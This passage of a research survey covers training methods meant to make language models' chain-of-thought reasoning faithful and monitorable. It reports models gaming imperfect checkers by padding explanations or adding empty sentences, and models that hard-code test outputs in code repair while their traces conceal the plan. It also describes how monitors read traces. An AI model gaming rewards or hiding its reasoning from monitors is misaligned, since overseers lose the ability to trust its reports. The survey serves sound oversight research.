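Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote worked solutions for these tasks as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

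| Worked solutions used | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The small model may have been unable to find useful ways of writing out these problems by itself.

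This matters for VeriCoT's training recipe, in which the model was fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces before DPO. The fine-tuning may itself have made the model's answers depend more on its traces. An experiment to isolate DPO's effect would have to measure CIR both after fine-tuning and after DPO.

The second remedy adds SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either one generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, which would let GPT-4o mini solve the problem without following the reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore also used a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and that score rose too.

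The CIR reward has a different loophole. A model could increase its CIR by becoming worse at answering from a partial trace, even if it could have worked out the answer. Measuring its accuracy without a trace before and after training would help detect this.

The effect of the SR reward on CIR is the most encouraging result here for training on a checker's verdicts. SR is a judgement of the text, yet rewarding it made answers depend more on the traces. This is consistent with the same-text argument, which concerns what a verdict can establish about a given trace. A small model that learns to write down concrete intermediate results may well start using them, since they make the next step easier. The effect would probably be weaker in a model that can do the whole calculation without writing it down. The evidence is also thin, because Yu and colleagues couldn't afford the GPT-4o mini calls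 needed to repeat the SR runs.

### Whether trained models are easier to monitor

By contrast, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that training on correct answers often makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor, especially early in training. They call reasoning monitorable if a reader can tell from it what influenced the answer.

They mostly tested this with hints. A second language model, the monitor, read each trace and judged whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it cleared. A monitor that guessed at random would score at most 0.25.

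Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps. Averaged over the two models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. After that, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09. Data that tested whether the model followed detailed instructions gave the largest early gain, and science questions the smallest.

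This way of measuring the gains exaggerates the early rise and later plateau. The early figure uses the best score from any point in the first 300 steps, and the later figure is the change from that peak, so a score that only fluctuated would also appear to rise early and then level off. Still, the highest average scores were 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, well above what guessing could achieve.

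The gains were not universal. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it harder to monitor on code and on tests of whether it was hiding its abilities. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 when Xiong and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems it rarely solved, and 0.39 when they trained it on easy ones.

It is also unclear how much the gains are related to faithfulness. Scores tended to be higher when the model's outputs were less varied and its attention to the prompt was greater, and lower when the answer's attention to the trace was greater. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a trace mentions the hint but doesn't produce the answer.

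They therefore ran a second test, changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and checking whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, this measure and the monitoring score rose and fell together on most tasks, though the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model. Some of Qwen3-4B's improvement may therefore reflect greater reliance on the trace.

These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues started from models already trained on long reasoning traces, whereas Yu and colleagues' models had no such training. When Yu and colleagues added a small amount of it, reinforcement learning raised CIR in their experiment too.

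Xiong and colleagues also used rewards based on correct answers and proper formatting. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that models become harder to monitor when trained on rewards that favour something the developer didn't intend, as a biased checker's would. As a remedy, it proposes having a language model compare high- and low-scoring outputs and describe what the reward seems to favour, then using that description to train the model to discuss the reward in its traces.

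*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead rewards disclosure directly. A fixed language model judges the answer without seeing the trace. In a separate call, it judges whether the trace cites the planted influence as a reason, without seeing the answer.

### Training internal activations to match a checker

A developer can also use a checker's output as a target for the model's activations. In the format that Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, designed, the model writes an explanation and then a short claim that a program can check, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. A simple classifier takes the average of the activations over the explanation and learns to predict the checker's output. The training loss has three parts:

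$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{claim}} L_{\mathrm{claim}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{cons}} L_{\mathrm{cons}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $L_{\mathrm{claim}}$ is the loss on the claim, and $L_{\mathrm{cons}}$ is the classifier's loss. The weights $\lambda$ scale the last two losses. Training updates the model and the classifier together, so the activations change in ways that make the checker's output easier to predict.

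Ananthula and Kumarappan then apply a series of increasingly demanding tests:

1. **Correct claim.** The model makes the right claim, though the explanation may have played no part in it.
2. **Decodability.** The classifier can recover the checker's output from the activations over the explanation. The model may still not use that information.
3. **Swapping.** When another explanation replaces the original, the classifier's prediction follows the new text.
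4. **Causal influence.** When the researchers copy activations from one case into another, a procedure called activation patching, the model's claim changes to match.
5. **Generated text.** The explanation that the model writes describes the right thing.

The Lean experiment shows that a classifier can decode Lean's verdict perfectly by relying on the explanation instead of the proof. Ananthula and Kumarappan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,000 proofs that Lean had accepted or rejected. The classifier was right 51% of the time without the extra loss and 100% with it. They then paired valid proofs with negative explanations and invalid proofs with positive ones. The classifier matched the explanation every time and Lean's verdict only 1% of the time. The explanations came from separate lists of sentences for accepted and rejected proofs, so the classifier only had to learn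 which list a sentence came from.

The evidence for causal influence comes from a two-layer model trained on an artificial task with eight possible claims. In 64 pairs of cases, the researchers copied the activations over one case's explanation into the other case after the first layer. The claim followed the copied activations in 73% to 89% of cases for models trained with the extra loss, depending on the version, and in 31% for the model trained without it. Copying after the second layer had no effect, because there was no later layer to carry the change to the claim. The extra loss therefore made the claim depend more on the explanation's activations, at least in a tiny model with text written from templates.

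The code experiment had a very different result. The model received a short program and made 12 claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. The classifier recovered 98.6% of the correct labels from the activations over the explanation, compared with 28.6% without the extra loss. But the explanations described other programs. Given selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, the model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In a controlled rerun, the explanations stated the right running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

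Neither a pretrained GPT-2 nor a larger weight on the classifier's loss fixed this. Ananthula and Kumarappan increased that weight, $\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}$, from 1 to 10,000, and the quality of the explanations hardly changed. The classifier learned its task within the first pass through the data, so its loss fell to nearly zero and multiplying it had little effect.

However, the model was deliberately trained on code paired with the wrong explanations, so its wrong explanations are unsurprising. The experiment shows that training the activations didn't overcome bad text in the data, but it can't show how often the problem would arise with matching explanations, or in models much larger than the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. "Unfaithful" here also means only that the explanation and the claim describe different programs, which a careful reader could notice from the text.

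DPO has the opposite limitation, because its loss acts on word probabilities. It can make the text match a checker's preferences without ensuring that the answer depends on that text. Anyone who uses a classifier on the activations to look for this dependence would also need something like the patching test, because a model can explain the wrong program even when decodability is high.

### Training on a checker with known errors

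It is usually hard to tell whether a rising score means better reasoning or a better way of fooling the checker. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task in which a program can compute every explanation's true score.

The task is to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request has features such as the user's role, the destination and whether the data includes passwords. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can examine all of them. It finds every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any were removed. For example, if a policy's only rule is to block unauthenticated requests to public websites, "unauthenticated" and "public website" together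 form such a reason, and the user's role is irrelevant.

The true score is $2PR/(P+R)$, minus deductions if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared this exact checker with several flawed ones. An answer-only checker checks only whether the text states the right decision. A sufficiency checker, a common stand-in for explanation quality, tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It doesn't penalise irrelevant features, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when they are added.

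Before training anything, they measured each checker's selection error, which is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error. The selection error was 0.504 for the answer-only checker and 0.208 for the sufficiency checker.

Selection error is also the rate at which a checker would mislabel preference pairs if a developer drew two explanations from the same mixture, labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen, and broke ties at random. For example, suppose three features form the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites all three and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so its true score is 0.55. One that cites just two of the three has a true score of 0.8. The sufficiency checker gives the padded explanation a higher score because the two features alone don't determine the decision,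 so the developer would label the padded explanation as chosen.

How ties are treated matters for the answer-only checker because most of its errors are ties between explanations that state the same correct decision. A developer who discarded ties would get few pairs from this checker, but those pairs would not be wrong half the time.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each checker and tested it on 96 cases from policies it had not seen. It scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

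| Checker used for training | Selection error | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Answer only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact, with 5% of features misread at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Exact, with 15% misread | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact, with 30% misread | 0.308 | 0.641 |

Training against the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the model reached 0.940 on that checker while its true score fell to 0.667. It did this by padding its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the problem.

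The sufficiency checker ranks about 79% of pairs correctly, but its errors consistently favour padding, which the model can easily produce more of. If the errors were random, the earlier formula for flipped labels would give DPO a best margin of 1.3 in favour of the better explanation, and training should help. With the actual errors, the model could learn to pad even from a fixed set of pairs, since it already cited five or six features on average before training.

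Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the answer-only checker usually gave all eight outputs in a group the same reward. This left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. DPO would have an equivalent problem, because a prompt whose outputs all receive the same reward yields no preference pairs.

A language model acting as the judge had a selection error of 0.090, and the model trained on its verdicts scored 0.865, about as high as the one trained with the exact checker. This was a single run, but it suggests that a checker doesn't need to be formal if it ranks explanations well.

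The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. In ten further comparisons on different software, the sufficiency checker always led to a lower true score than the exact checker, and the gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Random misreading at 15% lowered the true score by only 0.018 in the replication.

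The experiment also doesn't measure faithfulness, although Arunkumar and colleagues use the word. The program compares the cited features with the policy's true reasons, so even a perfect score would show only that the explanation was accurate about the policy. The model receives the policy and the decision in its prompt, so it is explaining a decision it didn't make. A model that worked through the rules would get the same score as one that recognised a familiar pattern if both cited the same features.

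### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Other researchers reward each step that a source supports. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions that require facts from several documents. The training data lists the evidence needed for each question, and a checker tests whether each step relies only on that evidence. The model can also reply that it doesn't know.

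FaithRL uses these verdicts to decide which steps an update affects. The version that worked best rewards only the supported steps in outputs that score above their group's average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps in outputs that score below it. Unlike DPO on whole traces, this doesn't make the supported steps in a poor output less likely.

During training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that were supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Gui and colleagues saw no meaningful rise with GRPO or with TruthRL, a method that rewards outcomes and encourages expressing uncertainty. Across three benchmarks, FaithRL gave almost the same share of correct answers as GRPO (82.4% against 82.8%) but about half as many wrong ones (7.3% against 14.4%), because the model more often answered "I don't know".

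The 31-point rise in supported steps was measured with the kind of check that the training rewarded. On mathematics problems outside the training data, where a language model compared the steps with reference solutions, the share was only about 6.5 points higher than with GRPO. "Faithful" in the method's name means grounded in the evidence. The results show that step-level rewards can improve grounding, but they don't show whether the model used the supported steps to reach its answer.

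*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method also called FaithRL. It rewards supported sentences. When it finds an unsupported sentence, it returns to the text before that sentence and has the model write a new continuation. The original and new continuations share a prefix, so when their rewards are compared, they work much like a Step-DPO pair made during training.

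The training method was tested on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. For a small DeepSeek-R1 model, the share of unsupported sentences in traces with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This result is more convincing because the language model that judged the sentences was not the scorer used in training. Training the same model only on correct answers made its answers better supported but its traces worse.

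Models also began to game the step rewards by writing sentences that were true but added nothing, much like the padding that the sufficiency checker encouraged. Nie and colleagues added a penalty for sentences that repeatedly return to the same earlier point.

One of their tests bears indirectly on faithfulness. They took traces that contained an unsupported statement but ended in a correct answer, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on that statement. The small DeepSeek-R1 model gave unsupported answers to these questions 59% of the time. This overstates how common the problem is, because they kept only the one question out of every five that caused the most errors. But it suggests that many of the unsupported statements reflected how the model had actually misread the passage. If so, those statements were faithful even though they were ungrounded.

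Training that only removed such statements from the trace would hide the misreading from anyone who audits it. Here, training seems to have corrected some of the misreadings as well. On a set of questions of this kind, the passage supported 41% of the original model's answers, 53% after training on correct answers, and 66% with the step-level method.

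## Building pairs from tests of faithfulness

A developer can also build preference pairs without a validity checker by ranking traces according to how much the model's answer depends on them. The labels come from the tests described earlier, such as cutting a trace short or inserting a mistake.

For a question $x$, a trace $c$ and an answer $a$, the probability that the model writes both the trace and the answer has two factors:

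$$\pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(c \mid x)$ determines which trace the model writes, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$ determines how it answers after that trace. The answer depends on the trace if $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$ changes when $c$ changes. Pairs of different traces mainly train the model to write some traces more often than others. To train how the model uses a trace, a developer can put one trace in the prompt and pair two different answers to it.

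### Correct chains over counterfactual ones

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it a chain of reasoning that supported a different answer. They developed a method called FRODO to make small models use their reasoning more reliably.

FRODO uses one model to write the reasoning and another to read the question and the reasoning and give the answer. For each question, GPT-3 supplied a correct reasoning chain and some incorrect ones, which were either irrelevant or "counterfactual", meaning they could lead to a different answer. FRODO then used DPO to train the writing model to prefer the correct chain.

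These pairs don't test dependence. The instructions to GPT-3 fixed each label before either small model had processed the chains, and the answering model could still ignore whatever chain it received. Paul and colleagues therefore trained the answering model separately, with a loss that includes these two terms:

$$-\log P(a_w \mid x, c_w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log P(a_l \mid x, c_l)$$

Here $c_w$ and $a_w$ are the correct chain and answer, and $c_l$ and $a_l$ are the counterfactual chain and the answer it leads to. The question is the same in both terms, so the model can make both losses small only by using the chain. A further term penalises the model unless the correct answer scores clearly higher after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward the opposite.)

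To measure how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning chain, Paul and colleagues swapped in a chain written for an altered version of the question and recorded how far accuracy fell. With a 3-billion-parameter model on StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 39.9 points after FRODO. It fell by 34.6 points when FRODO was trained without the counterfactual term, so that term accounts for much of the increase in dependence. Removing DPO lowered accuracy by about 2 points, but they report no swap test without DPO, so its effect on dependence is unknown. When they judged chains by hand, they rated slightly more of them as relevant after DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning (77% against 74% on one benchmark and 59% against 54% on another).

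### Replacing one step at a time

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, scored each step of a model's own trace. They first released the method under the name FRIT. It works as follows:

1. A program replaces step $i$ with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations. It finds the group of facts closest in subject to the step, then picks the fact in that group least similar to it. The model rewrites this fact in the style of the original step.
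2. The model continues the reasoning from the replaced step.
3. The score is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer $a$, where $c^{(i)}$ is the altered trace:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c^{(i)})$$

A score of 3 means the original answer is about 20 times as likely after the original trace as after the altered one. Swaroop and colleagues kept altered traces that scored between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and above it the text was usually incoherent.

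The current version of LIFT fine-tunes on these traces instead of forming pairs. Within each trace, the loss covers only the continuation after the replaced step, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. Higher-scoring traces get more weight in the loss. To protect accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues also append the true answer to the higher-scoring traces and train on it with an adjustable weight.

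These two aims conflict. The continuation uses the irrelevant fact to reach a different answer from the original. If the original answer was right, training the model to give it anyway rewards the model for ignoring the continuation. The results fit this reading. With no weight on the true answer, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 3.14 on GSM8K but got only 39% of the problems right. With half the usual weight, the score was 1.81 and accuracy was 82%. With the full weight, the score was 1.33 and accuracy was 87%.

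The table compares models trained with LIFT at full weight with models fine-tuned only for accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA score | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

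On a third benchmark, SVAMP, scores roughly doubled and accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's 9-point drop on GSM8K is larger than their margins of error.

Scores on the test of cutting a trace short also rose for every model and benchmark, although LIFT doesn't train on that test. However, the comparison models had learned from final answers without reasoning, which may have taught them to rely less on their traces and so exaggerated LIFT's advantage.

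In one example, Swaroop and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic dance genre, at a funeral. The model answered yes both before and after LIFT, and both traces relied on the same two facts, that the music is upbeat and funerals are sombre. Every step scored 0 before training and about 3 afterwards. Checking the traces for validity would give no reason to prefer either one.

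### The most and least faithful of forty traces

FaithMATE applies the usual pairing procedure to scores from tests of faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 traces per question and scored them all with one test. The highest-scoring trace became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. They trained some models on these pairs with DPO and fine-tuned others on the chosen traces alone.

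They used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with questions from OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). They then evaluated each trained model with six measures:

- Four measures change the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. The score is based on how much the probability of the original answer changes.
- CC-SHAP compares the words in the question that most influenced the trace with those that most influenced the answer. It was too slow to use for making pairs.
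- The unlearning measure is the share of steps that change the answer when the model forgets them. This is stricter than the rule described earlier, which counts a trace as faithful if any one step does so.

Sun and colleagues group the first five measures together, called text-based measures here. The table shows how often training on one kind of measure improved the other. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its detailed results.

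| Pairs or examples chosen by | Measured by | Cases that improved | With DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text-based measure | Unlearning | 40 of 48 | 18 of 24 |
| Unlearning | Text-based measures, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 | 12 of 15 |
| Unlearning | Text-based measures, LogiQA | 23 of 25 | 14 of 15 |

The count of 23 out of 25 leaves out Llama after fine-tuning on LogiQA, because its results were unusually poor. Including it would give 24 out of 30, since four of its five text-based scores fell. The exclusion doesn't affect the DPO results, which remain the strongest evidence that training on unlearning carries over.

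The gains were small, averaging 0.020 across all measures with DPO and 0.013 with fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for some results by resampling the test questions, so the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs, which can be large.

Training on unlearning is also slow. Scoring one trace took about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, compared with 0.04 seconds for the filler test. At that speed, scoring 40 traces to make a single pair would take more than 13 hours.

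Averaged over DPO and fine-tuning, training on the filler test improved the unlearning score about four fifths as much as direct training did, so the test looks like an attractive substitute. The results for DPO alone are less encouraging. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test produced about 65% of the improvement from direct training. On LogiQA, it lowered the unlearning score by 0.005 on average, while direct training raised it by 0.015.

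A closer look at the filler score suggests why. It equals:

$$p(a \mid x, c) - p(a \mid x, \text{filler})$$

The second term doesn't depend on the content of the trace. If two traces lead to the same answer, and the length of the filler makes little difference, the trace that leaves the model more confident scores higher. A trace can leave a model confident simply because it argues clearly for one answer.

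### When the measures disagree

Gains on one text-based measure often did not carry over to another. Among the four tests that change the trace, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, compared with about 36 expected by chance on each dataset.

The clearest conflict was between inserting mistakes and paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues trained on inserted mistakes, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on inserted mistakes by changing its answer when the text changes, and on paraphrasing by keeping its answer the same, so a model that becomes more sensitive to any change in wording will improve on the first and get worse on the second.

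Sun and colleagues also read the traces behind Qwen's largest gains on OpenBookQA. Some of the changes had little to do with dependence. In two cases, the score for cutting the trace short rose because the decisive information now came later and was cut off. In eight others, the score for inserted mistakes rose after the model dropped redundant explanation, and the average trace shrank from 899 to 730 characters. Repetition probably helps a model recover from an inserted mistake, so training on this test may discourage useful double-checking.

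A trace can also become more faithful while its answer stays wrong. Of 15 questions with large gains on at least two measures, 4 ended in a wrong answer. One was about which wheel would stop a car soonest. Before training, the model reasoned that dry brake pads give the most friction, then chose the wheel with wet pads. Afterwards, it reasoned that water "acts as a bonding agent" and increases friction, and again chose wet pads. The score on the test that cuts the trace short rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

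The new trace explains that choice better, at least by this measure, but its premise is false, so a checker that tests grounding should fail it.

DPO raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by an average of 6.3 points but barely changed it on LogiQA. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from selecting traces by faithfulness.

### Following an edited result

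In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) directly trained the model to use the trace. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer, so every edit to that result leads to one correct answer.

In one example, a short program adds 1 to its input, stores the result as $y$, and returns $2y$. For an input of 3, the model correctly writes $y = 4$ and answers 8. The researchers then change the written value to $y = 7$ and have the model complete the answer. A model that uses the trace should now answer 14.

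They tested 12 models on four tasks: grading chemistry answers against a checklist, checking claims against evidence, checking claims against tables, and tracing code. Models often gave answers that agreed with their intermediate results, but ignored edits to those results. On the code task, the answers of the largest model, Qwen3 235B, followed from its trace 74% of the time, but did so both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the answer from the program itself, so it had little need of the trace.

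To make preference pairs, Somov and colleagues put the edited trace in the prompt. The chosen answer follows the edit (14 in the example), and the rejected answer keeps the original result (8). The table shows how often the answer followed from the trace both before and after an edit.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, before → after DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52% → 73% | 27% → 29% |
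| Claims and evidence | 31% → 29% | 26% → 29% |
| Claims and tables | 19% → 26% | 17% → 18% |
| Tracing code | 30% → 37% | 22% → 34% |

DPO helped in seven of the eight cases, though often only slightly. Stronger instructions to follow the trace worked less reliably. The strongest instruction raised Qwen's chemistry result to 63% but lowered its result on claims and evidence to 21%.

With DPO, Qwen's accuracy on claims and evidence rose from 63% to 92%, and its answers agreed with its own checklist 93% of the time, up from 72%. But it was no more likely to follow an edited checklist. Measuring only correctness and consistency would not have revealed this.

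Letting a program calculate the answer worked much better than giving the model instructions. The model passed its intermediate result to the program, and in most cases the gap between the rate of agreement before edits and the rate of agreement both before and after them fell below 3 points. The answer then depends on the result the model passes on, but this method is possible only when a fixed rule leads from the intermediate result to the answer.

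A more basic objection is that these pairs can reward wrong answers. The program returns 8, so a model that notices the false value and corrects it gives the rejected answer. Training on many such pairs could make a model more likely to accept errors in its own reasoning.

A developer could avoid this by using only edits that fix a mistake, because the chosen answer would then also be correct. But a model could reach the correct answer by solving the problem again without using the fix, so these pairs would do less to teach the model to rely on its written reasoning.

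### Rewards and updates instead of pairs

Sun and colleagues used fixed pairs because most of their tests were too slow to run throughout reinforcement learning. It is an open question whether, with faster tests, reinforcement learning would produce more faithful traces than DPO. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with DPO on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

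With the largest model, GRPO and DPO had similar accuracy (75.5% and 74.0%), but GRPO scored higher on both measures the researchers call faithfulness. One uses a trained model to estimate whether the reasoning entails a reference explanation (0.491 against 0.314). The other is a model judge's rating of coherence and correctness (0.748 against 0.576). Both measures evaluate only the text, so they can't show whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

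The DPO and GRPO models also differed in more than the training method. DPO learned from an existing set of about 1,200 preference pairs, while GRPO received rewards for formatting and correct answers. The smaller models' results also suggest problems with training or formatting, because the 1.5-billion-parameter versions got 25% and 32% of the problems right, while a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 72% before DPO in the near-miss experiment described earlier.

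*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used GRPO to directly reward dependence on the reasoning trace. It trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, plus 0.3 if cutting the trace short would have changed the decision.

A model can earn this reward by coming to need a trace without using what the trace contains. Before training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, this model almost always chose to speak, so disrupting the trace tended to push it towards speaking regardless of what the trace had contained. The changed decisions are therefore not clear evidence that the model used the trace's content.

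Mendi and Bent estimated the effect of the content from the difference between the two rates, which was 12.6 points for the untrained model. The model kept more of its original decisions with the half-trace than with filler, so the content had some influence. After training with the dependence reward, the difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs. With a reward only for correct decisions, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. The dependence reward therefore didn't increase reliance on the content beyond that of the untrained model.

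Results from runs with the same reward also spanned 18 points, so a single training run is weak evidence. Small gains from DPO could likewise reflect variation between runs.

A similar problem appears in Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They separate three properties that a trace should have:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough information to determine the answer.
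- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a trace may be necessary but incomplete if the answer depends on it and it omits a hint that influenced the answer.

Jia and colleagues first tried to measure necessity by blocking the model's access to its trace while it answered. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of its traces and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 54%, but blocking the trace affected the DeepSeek model more. This is another reason not to treat the effect of removing a trace as a measure of faithfulness.

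Their training method needs no preference pairs or extra reward. The version that worked most consistently keeps the ordinary GRPO reward but lets only the computation at the trace's tokens contribute directly to the parameter update. The aim is to strengthen the route from the prompt through the trace to the answer, rather than shortcuts that bypass the trace.

They tested this on a code-repair task where models could pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Models learned to cheat under both ordinary GRPO and the modified version. With ordinary GRPO, their traces almost never showed the plan to cheat. The modified version did not reduce cheating, but the traces showed the plan much more often, which made the cheating easier to detect.

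### A proposal for scoring validity and dependence separately

A validity checker can favour a sound trace that the model ignores, and a dependence test can favour a false one that the model follows. A developer could use both scores and keep only the comparisons on which they do not conflict. The following design is a proposal that none of these experiments tested:

1. Sample several traces for a question and run a validity checker on each, setting aside any that it can't decide.
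2. Change a value in each trace and let the model continue. Repeat this for different steps, and record how often the final answer changes to the one that the edit implies.
3. Reword the same steps without changing their meaning, and record how often the answer changes. Subtract this rate from the rate in step 2 to get the dependence score.
4. Pair two traces only if one is no worse on either score and clearly better on at least one.

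The subtraction deals with the loophole in *Why2Speak*. If any disturbance to the text changes the answer, both rates rise and the dependence score stays low. The edits should also not directly state the final answer, because a model could follow such an edit by copying the answer.

Suppose the question is how many pens remain if someone buys 4 boxes of 12 and gives away 19. The correct answer is 29. The model writes four traces, with dependence scores invented for illustration:

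| Trace | Steps | Answer given | Valid? | Edits followed | Changed by rewording | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 19 = 29. | 29 | Yes | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| B | 29 are left. Check: 29 + 19 = 48, and 4 × 12 = 48. | 29 | Yes | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 19 = 27. | 27 | No | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| D | 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 46. 46 − 19 = 27. | 29 | No | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |

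Trace A is at least as good as every other trace on both scores, so it becomes the chosen output in three pairs. Trace B is preferred to D because B is valid and D is not, and their dependence scores are equal. C is preferred to D because both are invalid but the model used C's steps.

B and C do not form a pair. B is valid but hardly affects the answer, while C contains an arithmetic error that the model followed. If the developer tested only validity, they would choose B and reward reasoning that the model doesn't use. Testing only dependence would lead them to choose C and reward the error.

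The pair that prefers C to D still has a problem, because C's answer is wrong and D's is right. A developer who has an answer key can add correctness as a third score and apply the same rule, which removes this pair and leaves four.

The dependence scores need enough tests to be reliable. If the model follows half of all edits to a trace, a rate measured from 10 edits has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The developer would need either more edits or a wide minimum gap between scores before calling one trace better. Running the validity checker first could reduce the testing needed, since two traces generated for the same question may share their opening steps and therefore some test results.

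The developer should also choose questions that the model can solve only with written steps. On easy questions, all the traces may have dependence scores near zero, and the pairs will then reflect only validity.

Even on those questions, the pairs mainly teach the model which traces to write and may not change how it uses a given trace. To find out, the developer could repeat the training several times and evaluate the models with a test that wasn't used to make the pairs, such as unlearning. The developer would also need to plant hints, because the model can follow every edit to a trace even if the trace leaves out the reason the model originally favoured that answer.
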